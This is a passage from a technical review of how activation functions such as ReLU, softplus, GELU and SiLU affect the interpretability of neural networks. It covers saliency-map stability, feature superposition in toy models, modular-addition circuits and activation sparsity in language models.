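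They added random noise to each test image, at a level that changed the predictions little, and measured the correlation between the saliency maps before and after. A value of 1 means that the noise left the map's pattern unchanged. The table shows the results for their highest noise level, with each network's accuracy on clean images in brackets:

| Activation function | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.0005 | Weight decay 0.005 |
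|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (85.8%) | 0.45 (88.6%) | 0.62 (86.1%) |
| softplus, β = 10 | 0.34 (85.6%) | 0.49 (88.8%) | 0.64 (86.1%) |
| softplus, β = 5 | 0.39 (85.6%) | 0.53 (88.8%) | 0.64 (85.4%) |
| softplus, β = 1 | 0.61 (85.6%) | 0.63 (86.8%) | 0.71 (83.4%) |
| softplus, β = 0.5 | 0.67 (84.5%) | 0.67 (85.4%) | 0.85 (77.6%) |

Smoother functions gave steadier maps in every column, but at β = 5 and 10 the gains were small at this noise level, and at β = 1 the best networks lost almost two points of accuracy. Weight decay had just as large an effect. Strengthening it raised a ReLU network's score from 0.32 to 0.62, about the same as softplus with β = 1 and no weight decay, and the ReLU network was slightly more accurate. The test used random noise rather than targeted attacks. The table compares single training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

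Training could have cancelled the smoothing, since rescaling a softplus network's weights can make it behave like one with a larger β. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this did not happen. The overall size of the weights stayed about the same regardless of β.

The choice of explanation method mattered more than the activation function. For the ReLU network in the table's first cell, the plain gradient gave a correlation of 0.32, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the layers, gave 0.91. In a network that combined weight decay, softplus with β = 10 and a direct penalty on curvature, the correlations rose to 0.73 for the plain gradient and 0.98 for relevance propagation.

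Smooth activation functions can make explanation maps more stable, but a curvature penalty can do so without replacing ReLU. Wang and colleagues penalised the curvature of a ReLU network's training loss. The loss is curved even when the network is not, because it includes a smooth function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities. Under targeted attack, networks trained with the penalty had much steadier maps than ordinary ReLU networks on nearly every measure.

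In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained matched networks and used an average spatial frequency to measure how much of a saliency map consists of fine, pixel-to-pixel variation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the score was 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a network trained with softplus at β = 0.9. They repeated the measurements on three datasets with ten random initialisations each, and the maps consistently grew coarser as β fell. To compare the networks fairly, they stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset.

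### Whether a steadier map is a truer one

A map that gave every image the same scores would be perfectly steady but useless. The manipulated dog image's map was correct in the sense that it showed the ReLU network's gradient at that image. Replacing ReLU with softplus gives the gradient of a different network, and that gradient may or may not describe the original network better than its own gradient does.

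A smoothed gradient map can describe a ReLU network's response to large changes better than the true gradient does, but its response to tiny changes worse. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of −0.05. Its gradient is zero, which predicts no change in the output. If the pre-activation rises by 1, the output actually rises by 0.95, and if it falls by 1, the output stays at zero. The softplus slope at β = 1 is 0.49, so it predicts a rise of 0.49 and a fall of 0.49, respectively. Both predictions are wrong, but their average squared error is 0.23, against 0.45 for the true gradient. For changes of 0.01, however, the true gradient is exactly right, while the softplus slope still predicts a change in the output.

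Researchers measure this kind of error as infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts for a random perturbation and the actual change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits. As smoothing increased, the maps kept getting steadier, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, also cites evidence that averaging explanations can drastically reduce faithfulness, as well as a proof that averaging increases it under some assumptions.

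Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured infidelity after replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained Inception image classifier. Infidelity dropped substantially, and replacing max-pooling, another sharp operation, with a smooth version had a similar effect. However, the replacement changed the network's function as well as its saliency map. A linear prediction fits a smoother function better, so the lower infidelity need not mean that the new map describes the original classifier more accurately.

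Their text experiments do not settle whether the activation function affects the explanations. The text model was BERT, which already uses GELU, and they did not report replacing its activation function. They randomised its weights layer by layer to see whether the explanations changed, as explanations should if they depend on what the model has learned. The text explanations changed more than the image ones, but the difference could come from the data, the architecture or the method of scoring words.

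When a network is trained with the smooth function, its gradient explains the network itself rather than a substitute. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison, applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered its frequency score from 0.390 to 0.286 but moved the map away from the network's own gradient. The softplus network scored 0.202 with its plain, exact gradient. The experiment did not test whether the highlighted pixels drove the predictions, and this has not been shown for either kind of network.

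### Interactions between inputs

Saliency maps score inputs one at a time, but inputs often matter in combination. In a film review, "not bad" is favourable, though each word alone is negative. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians to measure such effects. The method builds on Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each input's average by how far that input moved. The scores add up to the change in the output from baseline to actual input.

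Integrated Hessians applies this procedure twice, to find how much one input affects another input's score. For a baseline of zero, the interaction between inputs i and j is

xᵢxⱼ ∫∫ ab · ∂²f(abx)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ da db

with a and b each running from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. In a ReLU network it is zero inside every linear region, so the method finds no interactions at all. The interactions are real, but they occur entirely at the boundaries, where the second derivative does not exist.

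The function f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either or both are 0, so the inputs interact. But the formula gives an interaction of 0 and an individual effect of about 0.15 for each input, for a total of 0.31 instead of 1. With softplus at β = 10, the individual effects are 0.33 each and the interaction is 0.17, which counts once in each direction, so the total is 1.

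Janizek and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus in finished networks, without retraining. They proved for a single-layer network that a smaller β lets the calculation converge in fewer steps, and observed the same in deeper networks. They needed no replacement for a film-review classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model that uses GELU, and there they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". Networks trained with smooth functions have a practical advantage because the analysis applies to the network itself rather than to an altered copy. This does not mean that those networks have learned simpler interactions.

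### Gradients in transformers with GELU or SiLU

Recent work on transformers has exposed a disadvantage of smooth functions. Many methods multiply each value by its gradient and treat the product as that value's contribution to the output. For a ReLU neuron this is exact, because its slope times its pre-activation equals its output. For a SiLU neuron it can be badly wrong:

| Pre-activation | SiLU's output | Slope × pre-activation | Gate × pre-activation |
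|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

At −3, even the sign is wrong because the curve slopes downwards there. *LibraGrad* (2024) identifies GELU, SiLU, the multiplication in SwiGLU, attention and normalisation as operations that stop contributions from adding up to the output. Older architectures built from ReLU and linear layers do not have this problem once bias contributions are included.

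The usual remedy comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes how each neuron in a ReLU network divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases and small stabilising terms absorb. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives an identity rule for GELU and SiLU, which passes the relevance at the function's output unchanged to its input. Implementing the rule involves writing the output as the pre-activation times a gate and holding the gate constant when computing gradients, which gives the last column of the table. *RelP* (2025) uses the same rule to trace which internal components of a language model produce a given behaviour.

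Holding the gate constant gives the correct output but the wrong slope, as in the earlier two-neuron network. Relevance scores can therefore add up correctly and still misrepresent what would happen if an input changed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares such scores with the effect of deleting inputs one at a time, and warns that the linear approximations used in relevance propagation can introduce errors where activations interact nonlinearly.

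Some newer methods treat sharp and smooth functions almost identically. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the slope in the gradient calculation with a softened gate, so that ReLU neurons just below their threshold also contribute. It uses the same gate for ReLU and GELU, Φ(z/τ), where τ sets the amount of softening. The rule for passing credit backwards is therefore the same for both functions, although their forward computations still differ.

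In transformers, the architecture may matter more than the activation function. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the maps from most explanation methods were more similar in grain for a vision transformer with GELU than for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLU. After comparing vision transformers with GELU and with ReLU, they attributed the similarity more to the transformer architecture than to GELU.

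## Small trained networks whose correct features are known

Saliency maps are hard to judge because nobody knows which pixels a classifier should depend on. With small networks, researchers can know the correct features by planting them in the training data or by choosing a task whose solution they can write down. They can also train networks that differ only in their activation function. These experiments test interpretability in two senses: whether individual neurons match known features, and whether researchers can write down the algorithm that a network has learned.

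### Squeezing features into too few dimensions

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition takes a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature, and compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers. It then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = f(Wᵀh + b) = f(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of biases, and f is the activation function. Each off-diagonal entry of WᵀW measures how much the directions of two features overlap. Since n is larger than m, the model must drop some features or let some directions overlap.

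The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the model stores the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. If the first feature has the value 1 and the second is absent, the two pre-activations are 1 and −1, and the model should output 1 and 0:

| Activation function | Rebuilt features | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, −1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1, 0 | 0 |
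| GELU | 0.84, −0.16 | 0.05 |
| SiLU | 0.73, −0.27 | 0.14 |

Without an activation function, the error is 1, all from rebuilding the absent feature as −1. ReLU removes all of this error as long as the two features never occur together. GELU and SiLU leave some of it, so sharing a dimension helps less. Dropping the second feature instead would give an error of 1 whenever that feature had the value 1. In this example, dropping it is better only if it matters less than about a twentieth as much as the first feature with GELU, or a sixth as much with SiLU. The formulas therefore suggest that smooth functions should reduce superposition somewhat but not eliminate it.

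### Six activation functions in the toy model

In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) trained the model with ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and the softmax linear unit (SoLU), in which the largest values in a layer suppress the others. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss gave each feature less weight than the one before. One set of models compressed ten features into five dimensions, and another compressed two into one.

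In the two-feature models, ReLU nearly always led to superposition once each feature was absent more than 90% of the time, while GELU and SiLU models often stored just one feature in their single dimension. In the ten-feature models, GELU and SiLU generally put at most two features in any dimension, and when there were two, one dominated. Lad and Kostolansky took these results as a reason to think larger models would be more interpretable with GELU or SiLU. But when a two-feature model stores only one feature, its dimension is easier to label because the model has discarded the other.

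Lad and Kostolansky also trained models to represent 200 equally important features in 20 dimensions. As features became rarer, the ReLU models tended to settle at one dimension per feature and then at half a dimension per feature, where features form pairs pointing in opposite directions. None of the other functions produced these plateaus. ReLU had more superposition, but Lad and Kostolansky consider its opposite pairs easier to interpret than the "speckled" mixtures they saw with some other functions.

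The tanh and sigmoid results depend heavily on the task, which was to rebuild values between 0 and 1. Tanh models had almost no superposition and behaved much like models with no activation function. Lad and Kostolansky attribute this to tanh's output range of −1 to 1, whose negative half is useless for this task. Sigmoid, which has the same S shape but outputs values between 0 and 1, led to superposition in every dimension once features were even occasionally absent.

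An informal rerun of the original toy-model code with 26 activation functions gave mixed results. GELU again gave less superposition than ReLU as features became rarer, but more when every feature was always present. Swish also gave superposition when every feature was always present, and with softplus every feature eventually ended up in superposition, however unimportant it was. Smoothness therefore has no single effect on superposition, even in this model. The losses were all small and differed little between functions, so training may only weakly favor one arrangement over another. Lad and Kostolansky acknowledge that starting weights can also change the outcome, and they used only one method of setting them.

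### A compressed layer with no activation function

The main limitation of these experiments is that f acts on the model's output. The compressed layer, h = Wx, has no activation function, whereas in an MLP layer the function acts on the neurons.

The individual dimensions of h therefore have no special status, as in any layer without an activation function. Rotating all the features' directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so a model that stores one feature in each dimension can compute the same function as one that spreads each feature over all of them. The overlaps between features are real properties of the model, but how many features each dimension represents depends partly on chance during training.

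The toy model also exaggerates the difference between the activation functions. An ordinary SiLU neuron can approximate ReLU by scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones. The toy model can't do this because it has no weights after f and its outputs must match features between 0 and 1. Its pre-activations therefore stay small, where ReLU, GELU and SiLU differ most. As a result, the finding that GELU and SiLU keep features more separate does not apply directly to neurons in a language model.

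### Moving the directions that matter

Bird's experiments are closer to an MLP layer because he applied the activation function directly to the layer he studied. When he rotated tanh's directions in his Spotlight Resonance experiments, the trained activations followed. When he used one more direction than there were dimensions, such as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, activations gathered between the directions in the small networks and along them in larger ones.

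Some directions seemed meaningful. In a network trained to reconstruct small photographs, images of ships and aeroplanes had negative values along one direction, while images of frogs and horses had positive values. Bird interpreted this direction as separating sky and water from woodland. He picked such examples by hand, and other directions showed no comparable pattern, so the examples are weak evidence about how interpretable the network was overall.

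A later experiment removed the special directions altogether. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh, which acts on each neuron separately, with a version that treats every direction alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

This version shrinks the whole list of activations x without changing its direction. It agrees with ordinary tanh along the neurons' own axes, so both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), while this version turns it into (0.63, 0.63).

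Bird trained five image-reconstruction networks with each function and examined an 18-neuron layer just before the function was applied. The activations collapsed into narrow beams with ordinary tanh, mostly along the neurons' axes or halfway between them, but stayed spread out with the other version. The number of activations close to the planes defined by pairs of neuron axes rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the other version.

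He found the same contrast with leaky ReLU, which is ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs. Ordinary leaky ReLU and tanh both produced the beams, although only leaky ReLU has a corner. Both functions act on each neuron separately, as GELU and SiLU also do. The shape of the curve still had some influence on the arrangement. Tanh networks first spread their beams at right angles, while leaky ReLU networks went straight to opposite pairs.

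The directions of individual neurons also matter in a more ordinary image classifier. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) started with a convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated a layer's pre-activations, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. The retrained layers could not undo the rotation, though they should have been able to if any set of directions would do. When the researchers repeated this through successive layers, the error rose about as much as if those layers had random weights.

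However, networks that start from different random weights do not end up with the same neurons. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two such networks one to one as closely as they could, and the match hardly improved in wider networks. This complicates any comparison of activation functions, because a ReLU network and a GELU network will have different neurons even if the activation function has no effect on readability. Researchers therefore need several networks of each kind.

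### One algorithm with four activation functions

Researchers know what a solution to modular addition looks like. Adding modulo 97 means keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with a single layer of 256 neurons on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. He trained three networks with each of five activation functions: ReLU, GELU, SiLU, tanh and the quadratic z².

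Each neuron has one incoming weight for each possible value of the first number (a), one for each possible value of the second number (b), and one outgoing weight for each possible answer. Plotted in order, each of these three sets of weights usually forms a wave, and all three waves have the same frequency. Swaroop found that the outgoing wave's phase, which describes where it peaks, is the sum of the two incoming waves' phases.

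For example, suppose a neuron's waves complete one cycle over the 97 numbers and peak at a = 10 and b = 20. Its outgoing wave peaks at 30. The neuron is most active when a is near 10 and b is near 20, and it then raises the scores of answers near 30. A single neuron can't pinpoint the answer, but the network adds up many neurons with different phases and frequencies, and their combined contribution is highest at the correct answer.

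The table gives averages over the three networks. "Wave-like neurons" are those whose incoming weights have one clearly dominant frequency. The phase correlation measures how closely these neurons follow the sum rule, and the last column gives the accuracy when only these neurons remain.

| Activation function | Wave-like neurons | Phase correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy with wave-like neurons only |
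|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 233 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GELU | 228 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| SiLU | 242 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.956 |
| Quadratic | 81 | above 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Tanh | 251 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

For the quadratic networks, the counts and the correlation exclude dead neurons, whose incoming weights were all practically zero. These made up about 47% of the layer, and including them lowers the correlation to 0.940.

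Swaroop then tested whether the waves fully explain the networks. He kept only each neuron's frequency and phases, replaced all its weights with ideal cosine waves, and set the biases to zero. The rebuilt networks had an accuracy of 1.000 with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the quadratic function. If interpretability means being able to write down what a network computes, these four kinds of network are equally interpretable on this task.

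The activation function did affect the shape of the waves. In ReLU networks the incoming weights were close to square waves, alternating between a high and a low value. About 68% of the weights lay near one of these two values, compared with 38% for GELU and 40% for SiLU. A ReLU neuron therefore divides the values of a into a high group and a low group, does the same for b, and is active mainly when both numbers fall in their high groups. This is close to a logical "and", which is easier to describe than a response that changes gradually.

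Swaroop suggests that training favours square waves in ReLU networks because they work better with ReLU. In hand-built networks with 128 neurons, ReLU networks reached an accuracy of 0.80 with square incoming waves and 0.75 with cosine waves. With a quadratic activation, cosine waves were better, at nearly 1.000 compared with 0.986 for square waves.

The wave-like neurons also explained the ReLU networks slightly more completely than the GELU and SiLU networks. Removing all the other neurons lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with ReLU, 1.5 with GELU and 3.8 with SiLU. Tanh is smooth too, but its networks lost almost no accuracy, so smoothness alone does not explain the pattern. The sample was small, with three networks per function.

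In the tanh networks, the outgoing wave was sometimes inverted. Ignoring this difference raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.967. The symmetry of tanh probably explains the inversion. Shifting both incoming waves by half a cycle reverses the sign of a tanh neuron's output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but leaves the sum of the phases unchanged. Without a bias, the neuron's contributions to the correct answer therefore cancel on average. A bias breaks the symmetry, and its sign determines whether the outgoing wave should be upright or inverted. This would also explain why the rebuilt tanh networks, which had no biases, performed no better than chance.

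ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the quadratic function all bend upwards around zero, so their outgoing waves can be upright without a bias. On this account, the shared algorithm depends on that upward bend and does not require a sharp corner or outputs of exactly zero.

### Gated and ungated layers

None of these networks had gated units, which most current language models use. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, some with ordinary MLP layers and others with gated ones. The ordinary layers had 512 neurons and the gated layers had 340, so both kinds had nearly the same number of weights.

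They recorded how each neuron's output varied with the correct answer and calculated how much of this variation was at the neuron's strongest frequency. A neuron that followed a single perfect wave would score 1. They gave the same score to the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, each of which can combine many neurons. The figures are averages over five networks of each kind:

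| Measure | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of single neurons | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Score of the strongest component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Variation captured by ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

The waves were at least as clear in the gated layers as in the ungated ones, but they appeared in combinations of neurons. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would see about half as much of the algorithm.

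The multiplication inside each gated unit seems to cause this. In one gated network, the two factors scored 0.36 and 0.37 before the multiplication, and their product scored 0.22. Multiplying waves mixes their frequencies, as in

cos(2s) · cos(5s) = ½cos(3s) + ½cos(7s)

where s stands for the answer, expressed as an angle. Each factor is a pure wave, but the product is an equal mixture of two others, so its score is only 0.5.

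Switching the gate between SiLU and GELU made almost no difference. Single neurons scored 0.17 with either function, and the strongest component scored 0.48 with SiLU and 0.49 with GELU. Adding a gate had a much larger effect than changing the smooth function inside it. Smithline and Mascioli did not report results for a ReLU gate, which can output exact zeros and so could behave differently.

Scores varied considerably between networks trained in the same way, with standard deviations of 0.13 for ungated layers and 0.12 for gated ones. One ungated network scored only 0.09, and without it the ungated average would be about 0.40. The gap was clearer on a second task, adding 7 to three-digit numbers, where an ungated layer with 128 neurons scored 0.45 and a gated layer of the same width scored 0.07.

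Gating did not make neurons harder to interpret on every task. When the networks had to count how often each symbol appeared in a list of ten, 93% of neurons in gated layers responded selectively to particular symbols, compared with 33% in ungated layers. Smithline and Mascioli measured selectivity at the layer's first weighted sum rather than at its final output, so these figures exclude the mixing that multiplication causes.

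### Planted patterns in DNA

Genomics offers another way to test networks against known features. A motif is a short DNA pattern with a biological function, such as binding a particular protein. Researchers can plant motifs in artificial sequences and check whether the network's first-layer filters, which scan for short patterns, have learned them.

The architecture strongly affects what the first layer learns. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, varied the size of the filters and the amount of max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each stretch of the sequence. Networks that could easily assemble patterns in deeper layers tended to learn fragments of motifs in the first layer, while networks less able to do this tended to learn whole motifs, which are easier to recognise.

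The activation function can also matter. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* describes two such networks. The shallow one is designed to learn readable motifs with ReLU, while the deeper one tends to spread them over several filters. The paper reports, citing earlier work, that both learn robust motifs in their first layer when that layer uses the exponential function, eˣ, instead of ReLU.

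The exponential function is smooth, but it amplifies strong matches much more than GELU or SiLU does. It turns pre-activations of 1 and 3 into outputs of 2.7 and 20.1, a ratio of about 7. The ratio is 3 for ReLU, about 3.6 for GELU and about 3.9 for SiLU. Since GELU and SiLU are much closer to ReLU in this respect, the success of exponential filters is little reason to expect clearer features from the smooth functions that language models use.

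## Measurements of how many neurons are active

The modular-addition networks had at most 512 neurons in a layer, so researchers could examine every one. A layer of a language model has thousands, so explaining the model's output one neuron at a time is feasible only if most neurons can be ignored. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that can be ignored on a given input because their output is zero or negligible. It does not directly test any of the five meanings of interpretability, and it does not show whether sparser models score as more interpretable.

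### Why fewer active neurons might help

T5-Base, a language model from Google, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. An explanation of what a layer does on one token (a word or part of a word) has to cover 1,536 neurons if half of them are active, but only about 92 if 3% are.

Sparsity should also reduce interference, because fewer pairs of neurons are active together. There are about 1.2 million pairs among 1,536 active neurons, but only about 4,200 among 92.

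Neither benefit makes the remaining neurons interpretable. A neuron that is active on 3% of tokens could respond to one feature that occurs in 3% of them, or to three unrelated features that each occur in 1%.

### How training pushes neurons below zero

Much of this sparsity comes from training rather than from ReLU alone. With random initial weights, a pre-activation is positive about half the time, so about 50% of a ReLU layer's outputs are non-zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) tracked T5-Base from that starting point and found that after training an average of only 2.7% of outputs were non-zero across all layers, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. Their summary figures are 3.0% for T5-Base and 6.3% for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. ViT-B/16 normally uses GELU, which they replaced with ReLU so that they could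 count exact zeros. This lowered its accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58%.

The percentage of active neurons can mislead anyone who wants fewer neurons to inspect. When Li and colleagues widened T5's layers, the percentage fell but the number of active neurons rose.

The fall in activity begins with the first training steps, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose a layer's ReLU outputs feed directly into the network's output f, so that f = Σ ReLU(pⱼ)vⱼ, where pⱼ is neuron j's pre-activation and vⱼ its outgoing weights. If the loss is ½‖f − y‖², where y is the correct answer, its slope with respect to one positive pre-activation pᵢ is

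Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ)(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random and unrelated to one another or to y, so every term averages to zero except the one where j = i. That term is pᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ on average. An untrained neuron contributes noise, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to reduce the neuron's output.

Few neurons may be active even when the data contain nothing worth learning. Li and colleagues trained an image model on random labels, and separately on images of random pixels, and in both cases fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. They also trained it on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that it had no pattern to find and could not memorise the examples. Roughly 10% to 20% of the neurons in the middle layers were then active, far below 50%. High sparsity is therefore poor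 evidence that each active neuron responds to something meaningful.

Pre-activations also drift negative with smooth functions such as GELU. Li and colleagues found that pre-activations in the language model BERT leaned negative with GELU much as they did with ReLU, but not with tanh. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to deeper ReLU networks and measured the drift with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, including on random data. The drift was weaker with GELU and SiLU than with ReLU. Across several architectures and six activation functions, typically 60% to 80% of pre-activations were negative, except in an image network whose normalisation re-centred them at zero. In a small GPT-style model with ReLU, nearly 90% of the neurons' outputs were exactly zero.

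### The same model with different activation functions

The cleanest test is to train one architecture several times and change only the activation function. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) did this with OPT 1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, training it on 100 billion tokens each time. They compared ReLU with Swish at β = 1 (SiLU), 1.7 (close to GELU) and 8. The four models performed about equally well, but sparsity rose with β and was highest with ReLU. In the published version of OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, 96% of the neurons' outputs are zero.

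*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports a similar comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, in which 94.8% of the outputs were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU.

The pre-activation distributions of the four OPT models also diverged gradually from an identical start, and those of the models with higher β became more concentrated around zero. This fits the earlier point about rescaling, since a SiLU neuron needs larger pre-activations than a ReLU neuron to get past the curved part of its activation function. The SiLU model's pre-activations apparently spread out, but not enough to match ReLU's sparsity.

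Mirzadeh and colleagues also took finished models with smooth functions, switched them to ReLU, and trained them briefly on another 30 billion tokens:

| Model | Original function | Zeros before | Zeros after | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | GELU | 1% | 94% | 66.8% → 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | SiLU, in a gated unit | 0% | 62% | 68.4% → 67.1% |

The pre-activations hardly moved during this extra training, so most of the new zeros came from neurons that were already below zero. The smooth models already had a pattern of "on" and "off" neurons, which ReLU made visible. But the two models still differed widely in sparsity despite having the same new function, so the formula alone does not determine sparsity. Moving the cut-off also changes it. ReLU(x − 1) would zero about 95% of Llama's pre-activations, and a model using it reached nearly the same accuracy as the one with ordinary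 ReLU.

Switching does not always go so smoothly. In *Stochastic activations*, a SiLU model fine-tuned with ReLU had 80% zeros but was no longer competitive.

### Outputs that are nearly zero

An exact count of zeros makes smooth networks look completely dense, because their few exact zeros are probably just rounding. The alternative is to count outputs below some threshold, but then the answer depends on the threshold. Take five neurons with pre-activations of −4, −2, −1, −0.1 and 2. The table shows the share that count as inactive under four rules:

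| Function | Exactly 0 | Smaller than 0.05 | Smaller than 0.1 | Smaller than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| GELU | 0% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| SiLU | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

A SiLU neuron can still have a significant output when its pre-activation is negative. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative and treats their outputs as close to zero. But SiLU outputs −0.27 for an input of −1 and −0.24 for an input of −2. The output is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude only when the input is below about −6.5 or within about 0.02 of zero.

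No fixed threshold on the output works for every network, because halving a neuron's output and doubling its outgoing weights can move the neuron below the threshold without changing what the network does. In a gated unit, the gate value is multiplied by a second sum, so a gate value of −0.05 may matter if that sum is large, and a gate value of 3 has no effect if the sum is zero.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, avoided both problems by measuring what each neuron adds to the layer's output. A neuron's contribution is its final value multiplied by its outgoing weights, and they called it inactive if the length of that vector was below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they calculated the error from removing all the inactive neurons at once:

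error = ‖sum of the removed contributions‖ / ‖the layer's whole output‖

If the layer's output is (3, 4) and the removed contributions add up to (0.6, 0.8), the error is 1/5, or 0.2. Small contributions can add up to a large error if they point the same way, or to almost none if they cancel.

In LLaMA-2 7B, which has SwiGLU units, removing the weakest 70% of neurons on each token gave an error of about 0.2 and lowered performance on standard tests by about 1%. Removing 95% lowered performance by more than 5%. Most neurons in a smooth model can therefore be removed on any one token with little loss, but an explanation that leaves them out is approximate, whereas leaving out ReLU neurons that output zero introduces no error.

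Zhang and colleagues then trained four 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same data, using SwiGLU, ReGLU, ReLU and squared ReLU. At equal sparsity, the SwiGLU model had the largest error. Squared ReLU did best in most cases, with an error of 0.2 at 95% sparsity, nearly half that of ReLU and ReGLU. In all four models, performance held roughly steady up to an error of 0.2 and then fell.

The plain ReLU model performed worst throughout training, which seems to contradict the OPT results. But it also had no gated units, and the SwiGLU and ReGLU models, which did, performed almost identically. On this evidence, replacing SiLU with ReLU inside a gated unit makes a model sparser with little or no loss in performance.

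### How sparse recent models can be

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) applied one rule to the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose neurons are smooth gated units. The rule keeps the largest values in a layer until they make up a chosen fraction p of the total size, and sets the rest to zero. If the sizes are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and p is 0.9, it keeps the first three, for a sparsity of 40%. The study lowered p to find the "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which a model retained 99% of its accuracy.

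The table gives this level for the neurons' final outputs, the gates alone, and the layer's inputs, which have not passed through the layer's activation function. The last column gives the average number of neurons left in each layer when only the final outputs are cut.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Final outputs | Gates | Layer inputs | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 23% | 29% | about 3,400 |
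| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 53% | 51% | about 5,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 28% | 37% | about 6,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 17% | 42% | about 2,600 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 40% | 54% | about 9,500 |

Larger models tended to tolerate more sparsity, but they still had more neurons left to explain. The gates were usually no sparser than the layer's inputs, which suggests that much of this tolerance is a general feature of large models rather than an effect of the activation function. The critical sparsity level also varied between tasks and rose after instruction tuning in the larger Gemma models, reaching 84% in the 27B version.

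These figures depend partly on how they are measured. Szatkowski and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound, since a rule tailored to each layer could remove more. Their 52% for Llama 3.1 8B is well below the 70% that Zhang and colleagues reached with LLaMA-2 7B for a similar loss, but the models, tests and rules all differed. The two teams also disagree about how model size affects sparsity. Zhang and colleagues found that SwiGLU versions of LLaMA-2 had much the same error at a given sparsity from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that only the ReGLU versions became sparser with size.

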